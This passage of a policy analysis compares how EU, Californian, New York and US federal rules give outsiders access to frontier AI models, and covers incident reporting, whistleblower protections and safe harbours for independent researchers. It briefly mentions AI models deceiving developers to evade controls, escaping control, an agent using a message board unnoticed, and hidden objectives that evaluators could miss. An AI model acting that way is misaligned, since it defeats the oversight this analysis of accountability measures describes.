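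The company decides first what access is adequate. It must then describe the access it gave in a report to the AI Office, which can disagree.

The Code is more specific about time, giving "at least 20 business days" as an example of what suits most risks and test methods. The three working days that Britain's AI Security Institute had with Claude Opus 4.6 were far too few by that measure. Evaluators should also get enough computing power to repeat tests, and companies may not store or analyse the tests' inputs and outputs without permission.

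A company can skip outside evaluation in two cases:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. It must score no higher than the older model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and have no known features that would materially raise the risk.
- The company searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint a qualified evaluator.

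The second exception could be abused. Evaluators who need confidential information count as qualified only if they agree to protect it. A company could offer terms so restrictive that good evaluators refused them, then report that it had found no qualified evaluators. It would have to justify this to the AI Office and treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when judging the risk. How well these requirements prevent abuse depends on whether the AI Office asks evaluators why they refused.

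Once a model is on the market, the Code requires the company to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access. They should be able to use the most capable version on sale, read its chains of thought, and test the version of it with the fewest safeguards. The company chooses the evaluators and must publish its selection criteria. It may not retaliate legally or technically against them for testing the model or publishing findings, as long as they follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety.

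The company also can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of a finding, unless it has an exceptional reason, such as that disclosure would materially increase the risk. This limit covers evaluators testing models on the market, not those examining a lab's internal systems, so it wouldn't have applied when METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. The public waited ten weeks, or about 50 business days, for a summary of those flaws.

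### What the AI Office reads and the public doesn't

The AI Office receives a much fuller account than anyone else outside the company. Signatories must give it their report on a model "without redactions", unless national security law requires them. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. It must also explain how the company uses the model to develop or oversee other models. The public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

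Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like, but not to find rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 0.2% of runs, five random runs have about a 1% chance of including an example. The Code partly deals with this by requiring companies to hand over any particular run that materially helps to explain a risk, but this works only if the company has noticed the run.

The report is due by the day a model goes on the market, so a model that a company only uses internally, like Anthropic's Model 2, wouldn't require one. The company would still have to describe at a high level how it plans to develop its released models over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

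### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, mainly requires disclosure. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Outsiders can't always tell which companies have crossed the computing threshold, because labs often keep their computing figures private. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have crossed it.

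A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must also disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Under this wording, a company could comply by disclosing that none were involved. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have required annual audits from 2030 of whether developers followed their own safety rules. The final law has no such requirement.

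SB 53 covers internal-only models. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal ..." every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. Late in the process, legislators dropped a plan to make these assessments public, according to a second California State Assembly analysis. The office must limit access to staff "with a specific need to know", and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. Labs use the same need-to-know rule for their own secrets. It is a reasonable way to prevent leaks, but it means that few people can notice when one company's summary contradicts another's.

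When companies publish documents under the law, they may redact them to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This description resembles METR's redaction statements, but the company writes it, and nobody outside the company has to confirm that the missing passages are unimportant.

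SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception would probably protect a company that reported that its filters were on without knowing they were off, so the ban does more to discourage lying than to encourage companies to check that their statements are true.

The rules on incidents are narrow. A company has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", a category that covers:

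- access to or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury,
- harm from a catastrophic risk,
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury,
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Goyal and colleagues say the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting because the law's definitions mainly cover physical harm and catastrophe. The EU Code instead lists "a serious cybersecurity breach" as reportable in its own right, within five days of the company learning that its model was involved.

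New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Companies will have to report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours in some cases. Large developers will also have to register with the state and submit summaries of risks from internal use, currently every quarter (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

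New York has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act mainly requires companies to publish, register and report, so the centre may need them to volunteer access to anything beyond the public versions of their models.

| | EU (AI Act and Code) | California | New York |
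|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reports to the authorities | Full report when a model goes on the market | Summary of risks from internal use, normally quarterly | Summary of risks from internal use, currently quarterly |
| Deadline for incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 or 24 hours |
| Government access to models | On request | None | Not among the main duties |
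| Outside evaluation | Required of signatories, with two exceptions | Company must disclose how far evaluators were involved | Framework must address it |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a company with $50 billion in revenue, a 3% fine in Europe would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. A lab might reasonably decide to pay $1 million in California rather than reveal a training method, but it would be much less likely to make that choice in Europe.

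Illinois goes further than either state on audits. Its SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires independent audits of safety compliance, The Paypers reports. An auditor might find that a company followed its own rules without judging whether those rules are any good.

### What the US government sees

In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were not restored until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing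 System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Very little is public about how the framework operates. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to disclose details about it. Outsiders therefore can't easily find out how much access the government has or what it does when it finds a problem. If the government allows a model to be released, that is only weak evidence that the model is safe, because outsiders don't know what the testers could check.

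In late September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported that independent evaluation was one of its four safety measures and that Trump has called the accord "morally binding". The accord did not specify how the evaluations should be conducted, so labs and evaluators had to settle the details in private negotiations that autumn. The signatories could therefore all comply while giving evaluators very different access.

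The sponsors of the three state laws had asked for something stricter a few weeks earlier. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on labs to negotiate a joint framework for pacing AI development that third parties could verify. Although the sponsors had just passed laws on AI, they expected it to advance faster than governments could act.

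Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* compares three broader proposals before Congress: the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and The Next Web covered the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Amodei then outlined his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

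| Proposal | Evaluation and access | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Federal evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government can block dangerous models | Revised proposal, not law |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Federal evaluations | Government must approve an advanced model before release | Proposal, not law |
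| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Government can block models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Evaluators would need no licence | Government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Anthropic is rewriting a clause on overriding state laws |
| Amodei's plan | Mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside labs | Government can block risky training | Outline of legislation |

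The SAFE AI Act and Amodei's plan would both put evaluators inside labs, a decision now left to each company. A government evaluator would have one clear advantage over METR's team at Anthropic, because the company couldn't decline to renew the arrangement. But most of the Act's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, and labs may have replaced their current models several times by then.

When a government can step in also affects what it gets to see. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would not cover a model that a lab never releases. A power to block training, as in Amodei's plan, would be of little use unless officials knew about a training run early enough to stop it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let a leading company shape the rules in its own favour. Safety advocates considered Anthropic's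 leaked bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress, which gives his criticism some support.

### When employees want to raise the alarm

Auditors and regulators may never learn of a problem unless an employee tells them. In 2024, it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had to abandon a policy that threatened to take back stock options from people who didn't cooperate, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*.

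That June, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against staff who publicly shared confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". About half of the signatories were anonymous. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous integrity hotline and a board-level safety committee.

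SB 53 gave employees in California part of what the letter asked for. It bars companies from having any rule or contract that stops a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. An employee who meets the law's conditions can therefore report such a danger in a restricted project to any of these recipients, whatever the company's need-to-know rules. The provision doesn't protect reports to the press or the public.

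LawAI identifies several gaps in the law's whistleblower protections. The law covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which could mean a large share of a lab's staff or only a few people on its safety team, and courts may have to decide. Contractors and outside evaluators often do safety testing, but the law protects neither group. Protection for contractors was removed late in the drafting. The state's fine for breaking the whistleblower rules is only $10,000, but a company that retaliates can also be sued for damages.

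SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who makes a report gets monthly updates, and the company's directors and officers see reports and responses at least quarterly. Employees can use the channel in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they meet the stricter standard of "reasonable cause to believe". An employee who used the channel properly but was identified might therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliated.

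Labs have also made their own promises about how staff can raise concerns. Anthropic's policy gives staff several ways to report breaches of its safety rules, and OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy in 2024. These policies can cover concerns that the law doesn't, but the companies can revise them.

### Why part of the evidence may not be enough

A covered employee in California who wants to report a danger that isn't a breach of the law needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.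 LawAI worries that people will stay silent because they can't tell whether a new kind of risk meets this standard.

Need-to-know rules make this harder because they keep teams from seeing each other's evidence. In the earlier example of three teams that each notice one sign of a hidden fault, each team would put the chance of a fault at about 4%, but someone who knew of all three signs would put it at 39%. If one such fault in ten would cause a catastrophe, each team would see a risk of about 0.4%, while someone with all the evidence would see a risk of almost 4%. The law doesn't state what probability is enough, but the person with all the evidence would have a far stronger case.

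The OpenAI team that saw an agent using the message board in May 2026 would have faced the same difficulty. The team would have had to predict what agents might do with the board to connect it with mass injury or $1 billion in damage. Even OpenAI's incident responders didn't recognise the board's importance weeks later.

Any employee in California can report a breach of the law, which requires much less evidence because the employee doesn't have to show that anybody could die. If a company promises in its published framework to log every conversation and an employee finds a platform with no logs, that fact alone may be enough. Public commitments therefore help staff who see only part of a problem, provided the commitments are specific enough to compare with what they see.

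European rules set a more suitable standard for people with incomplete evidence. The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks, if they have "reasonable grounds to believe its veracity". The person reporting doesn't have to establish how much harm could follow. The AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An official who received reports from three separate teams could put them together, which none of the teams could do alone.

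In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security, without setting a minimum number of deaths. A lower threshold would produce more false alarms, and some reports would expose trade secrets for no benefit. These risks are a good reason to send reports to officials who can keep them confidential, but not to require proof that only a few people in the company could assemble.

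### Researchers nobody invited

Labs choose most of their auditors, but anyone with an account can test a public model. In 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute that companies' terms of service discouraged such testing. The terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited the tests that reveal weaknesses, such as trying to get a model to break its rules, and researchers who ran them could lose their accounts or face legal action.

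The group proposed two voluntary commitments. With a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its policy for disclosing vulnerabilities. In the United States, the main legal concerns are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and a section of copyright law on getting around technical protections. With a technical safe harbour, a company would also promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Many researchers need both, because an academic whose other projects depend on a model may fear losing access to it more than being sued.

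OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Before that, companies tended to protect only people who looked for ordinary security flaws, such as ways into other users' accounts.

The EU Code's ban on retaliation doesn't fill this gap, because it applies to evaluators a company has already selected. Uninvited researchers are valuable partly because nobody selected them, so they don't need a lab to invite them back and can publish without showing it a draft. They usually have only black-box access, so they are unlikely to find a well-hidden objective, but they can find visible failures that a small team of approved auditors didn't think to look for.

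A company can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker when both send the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent reviewers could approve research in advance, or at least consider appeals after a suspension. Their proposal would protect only people who could later justify what they did. That protection seems workable for most subjects, such as bias, bad medical advice or flattery. For biological weapons or hacking, a company has a much stronger case for requiring approval first, because a dangerous answer can do harm even if an honest researcher obtained it and reported it promptly.
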